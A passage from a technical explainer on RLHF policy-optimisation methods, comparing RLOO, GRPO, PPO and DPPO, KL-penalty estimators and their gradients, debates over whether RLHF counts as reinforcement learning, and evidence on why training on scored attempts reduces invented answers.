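Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Under RLOO, the first response's baseline is the average of the other three rewards, 0.33, so its advantage is 0.67. The second response's baseline is 0.67, so its advantage is −0.67. Under GRPO, the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards are both 0.5, so these two responses have advantages of 1 and −1.

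| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67, −0.67, −0.67, 0.67 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2.01, 2.00, 2.00, 2.01 | 0.007, −0.007, −0.007, 0.007 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Subtracting the group mean instead of the leave-one-out mean hardly matters. It shrinks every advantage by the same factor, $(k-1)/k$, which a slightly higher learning rate would undo. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much weight each prompt receives. A difference of 0.01 between scores in the last row has as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer in the first row. Such small differences are rare with a verifiable reward but common with a learned reward model, where they may be pure noise. Implementations such as the one in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) add a small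 constant to the denominator, which mainly prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. DeepSeek later dropped the division, and the version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean.

GRPO also has to combine responses of different lengths. The score-function gradient adds up the tokens' contributions. GRPO as first published instead averages over the tokens within each response and then over responses, so each token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response. Each token in a long bad answer is therefore penalized less than each token in an equally bad short one.

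A common alternative averages over all the tokens in the group at once, which creates what *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) calls sign-length coupling. If a good response has 100 tokens and a bad one has 300, three-quarters of the weight goes to making the bad response less likely. The paper proposes averaging over the tokens of all the good responses and the tokens of all the bad responses separately, so that neither set outweighs the other merely because it is longer. This made training more reliable across several models, all trained with verifiable rewards.

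### The case against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's mechanisms address problems that a pretrained model does not have. PPO was developed for games and simulated robotics, where the policy starts out random, gradient estimates are very noisy, and one bad update can ruin a training run. After pretraining and SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. They say earlier reports that REINFORCE fails on text mostly came from experiments on models that started out weak or random.

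They first tested the critic by running PPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data at four values of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. If noise were the main problem, a low value should have raised the reward.

Next they looked at clipping, which affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average in their runs. Turning it off slightly improved the results. They then dropped the ratio too, which left a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. Finally, they treated the whole response as one action, which, as described earlier, made little difference.

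The table gives the final win rates as percentages. GPT-4 judged the outputs against the reference summaries for the Reddit data and the preferred responses for the dialogues.

| Method | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogues (Pythia) | Dialogues (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
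| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO in the last column probably overstates RLOO's advantage. The PPO-trained model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong and doesn't represent the method fairly. The summarisation gap of about 10 points is more believable. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human judgments, or study what happens when training exploits errors in the reward model.

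Later practice has mostly followed them in omitting the critic. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe critics as resource-intensive to train and often noisy, and methods without one as common. Learned token values can still work, however. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, trained a model to estimate the value of each possible token, with the KL penalty included in the definition of that value. Their method matched PPO on the RLHF objective for summaries and single-turn dialogue, and a language-model judge consistently preferred its responses. They also show that the method is equivalent to a version of PPO in a specific sense, so PPO's poor results elsewhere may be partly due to its settings.

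Later evidence weakens the case Ahmadian and colleagues made against clipping. They used short responses sampled from nearly the current policy. Qi and colleagues found that with long responses and samples from an older version of the policy, training without clipping or any similar limit can collapse.

### Where the KL penalty enters

An engineer can put the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss, and the two choices are not equivalent in general. InstructGPT subtracts $\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ from the reward and treats the result as a fixed number. GRPO adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss as a separate term and differentiates it.

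The difference arises because the log-ratio itself depends on the parameters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, give the general rule for such a quantity $f$:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(y)\big]$$

The first term comes from the change in which responses the policy writes, and the second from the change in $f$ for a given response. Putting an estimate in the reward keeps only the first term, and putting it in the loss keeps only the second. Whether that does any harm depends on the estimate. There are three common ones, usually credited to a 2020 note by John Schulman. With $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$,

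$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

Suppose the policy gives response A probability 0.9 and response B probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.368. The estimator $k_1$ is 0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, and $k_3$ is 0.143 for A and 2.391 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.368, but $k_2$ averages 0.285, which underestimates the divergence.

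$k_3$ is attractive because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples than $k_1$. If the policy had moved only to 0.55 and 0.45, the spread of $k_3$ would be about 150 times smaller than that of $k_1$. At 0.9 and 0.1, the two spreads are about equal. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a good estimate of the divergence need not have a good gradient, and that GRPO's designers chose $k_3$ because it estimates the divergence well.

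In the one-parameter example, the true gradient of the divergence at this point is 0.198. The table compares it with the average gradient from each arrangement. The last column reports what Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025) observed when they trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with fresh samples at every step.

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient (true value 0.198) | Training runs |
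|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.198 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in the loss (GRPO) | 0.400 | Stable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

$k_1$ works in the reward because the gradient term it leaves out averages zero. In the loss, its gradient is only that zero-average term, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports a small simulation in which trying to reduce a divergence this way increased it.

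Putting $k_3$ in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here. The penalty is 2.391 for writing B and only 0.143 for writing A, so the update makes A even more likely and moves the policy further from the reference model. On average, the gradient of this penalty equals the gradient of the intended KL divergence minus the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, and the swapped one has the larger gradient in this case.

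GRPO uses $k_3$ in the loss, which follows the gradient of the swapped divergence. Liu and colleagues show how this affects single responses. If the policy has made a response 1,000 times likelier than it is under the reference model, the correct pull back toward the reference is proportional to $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, but $k_3$ gives 0.999. If the policy has made a response 1,000 times less likely, the correct figure is −6.9, but $k_3$ gives −999. The penalty therefore does little to restrain responses that have become much likelier, but makes very large corrections when the policy happens to sample one that has become very unlikely. Tang and Munos show that combining this version with a reward leads to the optimum of the forward penalty from the previous section, not to the exponential formula.

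Tang and Munos point out that when a response has many tokens, a penalty computed token by token in the loss ignores how an early token changes the divergence at later ones. With $k_3$, the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. The correct update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. Putting $k_1$ in the reward does this automatically, because the policy gradient already weights each token by the sum of the rewards from that token onward.

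GRPO's version is stable, but Shah and colleagues also found that it led to lower scores. At $\beta=0.05$, the Qwen model trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored a relative 6% higher on mathematics than the one trained with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training material. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%. These runs used verifiable rewards. The errors in the gradient don't depend on where the reward comes from, but their effect on performance could be quite different with a learned reward model.

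A simple repair keeps $k_3$ but multiplies the estimate by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ before differentiating. Zhang and colleagues propose this, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* does it. The ratio equals 1 for fresh samples, but its derivative is not zero and supplies the missing term. In the example, the two terms, 0.400 and −0.202, add up to the correct 0.198. The ratio also corrects for samples that aren't fresh, at least for each token separately.

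### Responses from a slightly different policy

The score-function formula takes an average over responses, assuming they are sampled from the current policy. Reused batches violate this assumption, as do the delays and rounding differences between the generating and training programs described in the previous section.

Suppose the policy now produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and it trains with a baseline of 0.5 on responses it wrote when A and B were equally likely. The correct gradient of the expected reward is 0.09, but the old batch gives 0.25 because half of its responses are B, rather than a tenth. Weighting each response by its current probability divided by its probability when it was written, which is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, corrects the result to 0.09.

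This correction is too erratic for long responses. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the weight for the whole response is about 145. PPO and GRPO therefore weight each token only by its own ratio. This leaves some error, because the text before the token also came from the old policy. Qi and colleagues prove a bound on this error that grows with roughly the square of the response's length. For the same drift per token, the bound allows about 70 times as much error in a 500-token response as in one of 60 tokens, the typical length in the RLOO runs, which is a good reason to limit the drift when responses are long.

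PPO's clipping may not be a good way to limit how much the policy changes. Qi and colleagues compare two changes. In the first, a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of new to old probability is 100, so PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. In the second, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$ does not clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved.

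Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), limits the amount of probability moved instead. In its simplest form, with $\mu$ as the policy that generated the text, it drops a token from the update when

$$|\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)|>\delta$$

and the update would push the two probabilities further apart. It never blocks a change that brings them closer together. With TMax's threshold of 0.1, the first change would pass and the second would not. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) adds that the rare tokens which ratio limits hold back are often the exploratory ones. The simple rule looks only at the token the policy wrote, so it can miss a large reshuffling among the alternatives. But a version that also tracked the 20 likeliest tokens performed about the same.

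Qi and colleagues tested what causes collapse by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a sound method should approach a perfect score. Methods with no limit on drift collapsed, even at the tiny learning rates usual for language models. DPPO came close to a perfect score. A PPO variant also collapsed when it measured drift from probabilities that the training program had recomputed, as much open-source code does, instead of the original probabilities from the program that generated the text. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about a quarter.

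They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse, and found it was enough to block updates on badly scored responses in which a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. A limit that rarely applies can therefore still be essential, which weakens one part of the earlier case against clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues' direct evidence that their runs went slightly better without clipping still holds for short responses and fresh samples.

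*DeepSeek-V3.2* applies a similar rule to whole responses, dropping a response from the update if its advantage is negative and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. The developers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. They also remove two sources of mismatch between generation and training. The model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so they record which ones were used during generation and use the same ones in training. They also record which tokens the sampling settings ruled out and exclude those tokens in training.

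The KL penalty can also help with stale samples, although it penalizes distance from the reference model rather than from the policy that generated the samples. Shah and colleagues trained on an arithmetic puzzle with generation lagging 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while those with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stayed stable with a $\beta$ of only 0.005.

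Most of this evidence comes from verifiable rewards, but Qi and colleagues also tried DPPO with a learned reward model, on two open models and two sets of preference data. In both cases, the reward rose faster and ended higher than with GRPO. Because a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean better responses, they also tested the trained Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2, where it won 80.9% of comparisons after correction for length, though the judge in that test is also a language model.

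## Whether this is reinforcement learning in more than name

The algorithms in the previous section all come from reinforcement learning, but some researchers doubt that RLHF is a reinforcement learning problem. A language model that writes one response and receives one score avoids much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult, so these researchers consider the training closer to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

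### What reinforcement learning usually involves

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. It reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a reward when the room is close to the target. The thermostat has to learn how the room warms and cools, so at first it switches the heater more or less at random. Real heaters also take time to work, which makes it harder to tell which decision led to a good reading.

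| | Thermostat | RLHF on single responses |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The room changes in ways the thermostat has to discover | Each token joins the text, and the next prompt comes from a dataset whatever the policy wrote |
| Exploration | Random switching at first | Sampling from a policy that already writes well, usually with no other mechanism |
| Delayed consequences | Each decision affects later temperatures | An early token affects later tokens and the final score, but nothing after the response ends |
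| Credit assignment | Working out which decision made the difference | PPO estimates this with a critic; RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage |

What RLHF most clearly lacks is an environment with its own dynamics. The textbook calls the implementation "very distinct from traditional RL".

### The argument that GRPO is supervised learning

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) examines GRPO with verifiable rewards, as DeepSeek used it for R1. In that set-up, the state is only the prompt and the policy's own past actions, which are the tokens it has written so far. Writing a response therefore amounts to picking one option from an enormous set, as in a contextual bandit. The reward arrives at the end, and GRPO spreads it evenly over the tokens, so the update does not depend on which tokens helped.

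From these two features they argue that GRPO amounts to repeated supervised training on responses that a checker has labelled right or wrong. They simplify the GRPO objective as follows:

1. Drop the KL penalty.
2. Assume that every probability ratio $\rho$ is inside the clipping range, so that clipping has no effect.
3. Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for every token in a response.
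4. Split the responses into right and wrong. With a reward of 1 or 0, all the right responses to a prompt share a positive advantage $A^+$, and all the wrong ones share a negative advantage $A^-$.

For a group of $k$ responses, where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, the gradient is then

$$\frac1k\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\frac{A^+}{|y_i|}\sum_t\rho_{i,t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})+\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{A^-}{|y_i|}\sum_t\rho_{i,t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\Big]$$

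With fresh samples, every $\rho$ is 1. The left half is then ordinary SFT on the correct responses, with a weight, and the right half is SFT in reverse, which makes the incorrect responses less likely.

The algebra is correct, but the reason for dropping the KL penalty is weak. Samineni and colleagues say that clipping already keeps the policy close to the old one, yet clipping doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the reference model over a whole run. Dropping the penalty does match many recent recipes, which don't use one. The assumption about ratios holds exactly for the first update on a new batch and less well after that, and they put clipping back in their own method.

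That method also simplifies the weights. If one response in four is right, GRPO gives it a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, whereas the supervised method always gives right responses 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. REINFORCE would use the same weights with a reward of 1 or 0 and a constant baseline of 0.5, so apart from the division by length, the "supervised" method is also a policy gradient method.

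### The experiments

Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Every method sampled five responses per problem from the current policy. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each of two Qwen-2.5 models solved after training.

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
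|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 78.2 | 37.7 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.2 | 76.9 | 42.4 | 70.8 |
| SFT on right responses | 51.7 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| Reverse SFT on wrong responses | 55.3 | 76.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 55.7 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 65.9 |

On GSM8K, the choice of method hardly mattered. On Countdown, the larger model did 5.5 points better with GRPO than with the combined supervised method, and 18 points better than when trained on right responses alone. With about 1,000 test problems, the standard error of these differences is about 2 points, so the 5.5-point gap is probably not due to the choice of problems, though another training run might narrow it. Training on wrong responses alone failed completely on Countdown. The untrained models rarely solved these problems, so making one wrong answer less likely presumably just made other wrong answers more likely.

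The GSM8K results held for larger models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 83.7% with the combined method, 82.4% with GRPO and 81.9% with PPO, so PPO's critic had no visible benefit.

One result does not fit the claimed equivalence well. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored about the same on GSM8K after training with the combined method (83.5%) as after GRPO (84.6%). On MATH-500, a different set of problems, the model scored 40.8% before this training, 49.4% after the combined method and only 34.0% after GRPO. Evidently, two methods can produce quite different models even when the scores on one test are similar.

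### Why responses grow

DeepSeek attributed the growing length of R1's responses partly to the model learning to reflect on and check its work. Samineni and colleagues attribute such growth to GRPO's division by response length, which makes the penalty per token smaller in longer wrong answers. The same division favours shorter answers among correct ones.

In their Countdown runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer under both GRPO and the combined supervised method. When the model trained only on right answers, right and wrong answers stayed about equally long. This is good evidence that penalising wrong answers lengthened the output in that experiment. But the cause they identify is the division by length, which an engineer can remove without changing the states or the even spread of credit. The division also does not explain why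 right answers grew slightly under GRPO, and a result from a small model on an arithmetic puzzle is weak evidence of what happened in R1.

### With a learned reward

Much of the derivation still applies to human feedback. With a reward model, the state is still the text so far, the score arrives at the end, and GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. But the responses no longer fall into two groups. Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 1.0, 0.1, −0.1 and −1.0. Labelling the first two good and the other two bad, with equal weights, would discard most of the information in the scores. One can still call the update weighted supervised training, but the experiments with equal weights don't show how well that would work with a reward model.

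Dropping the KL penalty raises the risk that the policy will exploit the reward model's errors. InstructGPT doesn't spread credit evenly across tokens, because PPO's critic gives each token its own advantage.

### No new judgements in the policy stage

In *RLHF without RL*, an essay from the ICLR 2024 blog track, Panchenko argues that RLHF is not really online reinforcement learning. Panchenko calls it a contextual bandit "at best", but is more troubled by where its information comes from. In ordinary online reinforcement learning, acting reveals something about the world outside the policy. In the last stage of RLHF, a frozen reward model scores the policy's own responses, and no new human judgements come in. Panchenko therefore finds it unsurprising that DPO can pursue the same objective by supervised learning.

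The description is accurate for a single round of training, except that the prompts can be new. Developers add new judgements when they collect more comparisons between rounds.

Training without outside information can still be reinforcement learning rather than supervised learning. AlphaZero, a standard example of reinforcement learning, learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules supplied in advance. Those rules determined the best moves, but finding good ones took an enormous amount of trial and error. Similarly, in RLHF the reward model, the reference model and $\beta$ determine the optimal policy, but nobody can compute it directly.

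Panchenko's objection also doesn't apply to the GSM8K and Countdown experiments, where the checker gives the policy new information about every response.

### Bandits and changing data

RLHF can be a contextual bandit and still count as reinforcement learning. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes the contextual bandit as a special case of reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it as the case in which actions affect the rewards but not the situations that follow. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (2022) reports that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook also treats it as a special case, and that in the "full" problem actions affect the next state too. By that usage, RLHF on single responses is reinforcement learning, but not the full problem.

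The source of the training data is a more practical difference. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) points out that the examples in SFT are fixed in advance. When the model generates its own training data, each update changes what it will train on next. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats SFT as a special case of reward-weighted training in which every example has a reward of 1 and the data never change.

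A proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) helps show why this matters. It considers a reward of 1 for one correct response and 0 for everything else, so the expected reward is the probability $\pi$ that the policy writes the correct response. If the model that supplied the examples wrote it with probability $q$, then

$$\pi=q\cdot\frac{\pi}{q}\ \ge\ q\Big(1+\ln\frac{\pi}{q}\Big)$$

because $u\ge 1+\ln u$ for any positive $u$. SFT on the correct examples maximises the right side. With $q=0.1$, the two sides are equal when $\pi$ is also 0.1. Once $\pi$ reaches 0.5, the right side is only 0.26, so it has become a poor measure of the expected reward. Sampling new examples from the improved policy sets $q$ to 0.5 and makes the two sides equal again. Iterative filtered training does this every round, while SFT on a fixed set never does.

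The critics accept much of this. The conference abstract of *RL in Name Only?* equates the standard approach with "outcome-driven supervised learning", and a later version calls it an "on-policy variant" of that. Samineni and colleagues now attribute the value of reinforcement learning in this setting to on-policy exploration and filtering by outcome, not to credit assignment. They still think reinforcement learning in a broader sense can be a great tool for language models.

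### Adding exploration

A policy that always wrote the same response would learn nothing from further sampling. Ordinary RLHF avoids this through random sampling, but developers can also reward novelty. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add a bonus of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a response that has appeared $N$ times in the data. A response seen 100 times gets a tenth of the bonus of one seen once.

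Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so a small network estimates how many times each has appeared. Each time a response appears, the program labels it with random values of +1 or −1 and trains the network to predict them. After $m$ appearances, the expected square of the labels' average is $1/m$, so the square of the network's prediction estimates the inverse of the count. The network gives similar responses similar predictions, so a reworded answer does not count as new.

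Bai and colleagues trained two models for three rounds, with new responses and preference labels in each. On AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for length, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model won 27.2% of comparisons in its best round, compared with 22.2% for online DPO without the novelty bonus. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the figures were 35.5% and 33.9%. In the last round, Zephyr's responses grew longer and its corrected win rate fell to 26.9%. The team suspects that longer responses earned the bonus because they looked new.

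Exploration can therefore improve results even though the team treats each response as the single action of a bandit. It may also help more in this set-up than in a single round of RLHF, because labelling new responses extends the preference data, whereas with a frozen reward model exploration can only find responses that already score well. The labels came from a small reward model, though, so the experiment does not show how people would judge the more unusual responses.

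### Environments that answer back

Panchenko made an exception for tool use and robotics, where acting brings in new information. Training agents has since become a large part of the field. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast the "degenerate" one-step problem of preference training with agents that act repeatedly and see only part of their environment. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the example of WebShop, a simulated online shop. The policy reads a page and an instruction, then writes a search or clicks a button, and the shop returns the next page. What the policy sees next depends on its search and on the shop's contents, so the state is no longer just its own past actions. GRPO can still give every token in such a run the same advantage.

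Logic puzzles offer a cleaner test of how much the state matters, because many sequences of moves lead to the same board. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, showing it either the starting board and its past moves or only the current board. Showing only the current board raised the share of puzzles solved from 93.5% to 97.1% for Sudoku, from 2.3% to 76.1% for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 0.1% to 75.0% for Futoshiki, a number grid with inequalities. Under supervised fine-tuning alone, the choice between the two made little difference.

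They did not let the model reason before each move, because it tends to work out the board for itself when it reasons. The gap would presumably be smaller in normal use. An email summary has no equivalent of the board, since the reward depends on the exact words. The result is more relevant to agents, such as a coding agent that could see the current code instead of a list of its edits.

Yuan and Xie also replaced GRPO's single advantage for each attempt with the correct advantage for every move. Without seeing the current board, the 4-billion-parameter model then solved 54.8% of Futoshiki puzzles instead of 0.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter model solved 28.9% of Sudokus instead of none. The smaller model still solved only 0.2% of Sokoban puzzles, even though the team had switched to easier ones. Scores fell where ordinary GRPO had already worked, from 93.5% to 90.8% on Sudoku for the larger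 model and from 61.3% to 44.1% on Futoshiki for the smaller one. These runs skipped the initial SFT, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that accurate credit can help a great deal when the policy almost never succeeds by chance.

### Which disagreements affect results

Whether RLHF on single responses counts as reinforcement learning depends on whether the term includes bandit problems, which is a matter of definition that no experiment can settle. Whether to call a method "filtered SFT" or "REINFORCE with a constant baseline" is also mostly a question of wording, because the two can produce the same update.

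The claim that credit assignment adds nothing holds only in some cases. PPO's critic did not help on GSM8K, but correct advantages rescued some of the failed puzzle runs, and the token rewards that Zhong and colleagues derived from DPO improved ordinary chat responses. If the training were supervised learning in the usual sense, a fixed set of labelled responses should work as well as fresh ones. The experiments on GSM8K and Countdown cannot test this, because every method in them sampled from the current policy.

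## Why learn from scored attempts instead of written examples

RLHF is harder to carry out than SFT, which only needs good examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) considers three reasons to use it anyway: most prompts have many valid responses, written examples contain no negative feedback, and imitating answers can teach a model to make things up. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external score as reinforcement learning, so these arguments support scoring the model's own attempts but don't favour PPO or any other algorithm.

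### Many valid answers

There are many good ways to summarise an email, but a written example shows the model only one. Take the three summaries from earlier, which mention a meeting, a meeting on Tuesday, and a meeting on Tuesday in Room 4, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the model has one logit for each. If the written example is the Room 4 summary, a step of SFT changes the three logits in the proportions −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. The step lowers the Tuesday summary's logit only because that summary isn't the example. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the gradient of the expected reward is −0.30, +0.15 and +0.15, so training on rewards raises the logits of both better summaries.

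Goldberg finds this argument intuitive but not convincing, because SFT works well in practice. One reason it works is that different people write different examples. Over a large dataset, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each response the same probability as the writers do, so the pushes against valid alternatives largely cancel. Training on reward alone produces less variety than SFT because it leads to distribution collapse.

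### Negative feedback

Suppose every email in the training examples mentions a date, and every example summary repeats it. The model could learn to give the date when there is one, or to always give a date. The examples fit both rules. An email without a date would expose the second rule, because the model would invent a date, but whoever chooses the examples may not include such an email.

Goldberg makes this point more generally, using learning theory. A careless or even hostile teacher can leave a learner with a wrong hypothesis by withholding the examples that would refute it. Withholding examples no longer works if the learner can try out answers and be told when they are wrong, provided the teacher answers truthfully.

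In RLHF, the learner can try any response, but only to prompts that the developer supplies. If those prompts are all emails that contain dates, the policy never invents a date during training, so it is never corrected for doing so. The reward model's scores are also not always accurate.

Negative feedback does not always help. In the Countdown experiments described earlier, adding negative feedback on wrong answers to training on right ones helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one.

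### Imitating answers the model does not know

Goldberg considers the last argument decisive, and credits it to a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. It concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as what causes flu. It doesn't apply to summarising a supplied text or writing a story. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Schulman described a pretrained network as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph into answers. The argument runs as follows:

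1. A pretrained model knows some facts and not others. We want it to answer from what it knows and otherwise to admit that it doesn't know.
2. The people who write examples can't tell which facts the model knows, so some of their answers will be new to it.
3. Training a model to give answers that are new to it teaches it to produce answers without any basis.
4. If the model instead learns from scores on its own attempts, its inventions will usually be wrong and score badly, so it will learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain.
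5. Truthful answers from memory therefore require training on scored attempts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether new facts do this kind of damage, using questions about people, places and organisations and Google's pretrained PaLM 2-S model. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and recorded its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was right, as with 36% of the facts. For another 24%, the top answer was right every time. The rest were in between, so knowing a fact is a matter of degree, but Schulman's distinction still holds.

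The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples were nearly harmless, and removing them hardly changed the result. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown examples did real harm. A linear formula fits the accuracy well:

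$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, accuracy is about 40.6% once the model has learned all the known ones, and falls to 36.4% when it has learned the unknown ones too. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data, though by less.

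In this experiment, the model learned the new facts but also got worse at other questions. Some readers of Goldberg's essay had objected that if fine-tuning updates the whole network, the model simply learns the new fact, as it would in pretraining.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that the model learned a habit of inventing answers, because Gekhman and colleagues measured invention by counting wrong answers, and some of those may come from forgetting. When the model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had originally always answered correctly was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Other work gives more direct evidence of a habit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in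 training. If so, examples that answered such questions with "I don't know" might teach the model to abstain.

The same study weakens the claim that developers can't tell what a model knows. Developers can question the model and drop the examples it doesn't know, as Gekhman and colleagues did, which reduced the risk without lowering performance. Keeping only the facts the model knows best would be a mistake, though, because training on facts that its top answer got right only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. This remedy is still supervised training, but it depends on sampling the model's own answers and checking them, which supports much of Schulman's point.

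*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the source of the training text matters more than its accuracy. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write short biographies and measured the share of its claims that were correct. The original model got 55.4% of its claims right when given retrieved documents, so those biographies looked like ideal training examples.

| Training | Correct claims (%) |
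|---|---|
| None | 39.1 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9 |
| SFT on the retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7 |
| DPO, preferring the more accurate of the model's own biographies | 41.6 |
| DPO, preferring retrieval-assisted biographies to the model's own | 23.5 |

Training on the more accurate examples produced a less accurate model. Negative feedback alone didn't help either, since the method with the worst result used it. Comparisons helped when the model had written both biographies without assistance. On-policy training automatically meets this condition because it only rewards text the policy wrote itself.

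This evidence supports Schulman's diagnosis better than his conclusion. Examples can do harm when they go beyond what the model has learned, but a developer can avoid much of that harm by choosing examples the model could have written. Training a model on another model's answers carries the same risk. Goldberg points out that the two models will have learned different facts, so the model being trained learns to make up answers when it lacks facts the other model has, and to decline to answer when it has facts the other model lacks.

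### What InstructGPT's figures show

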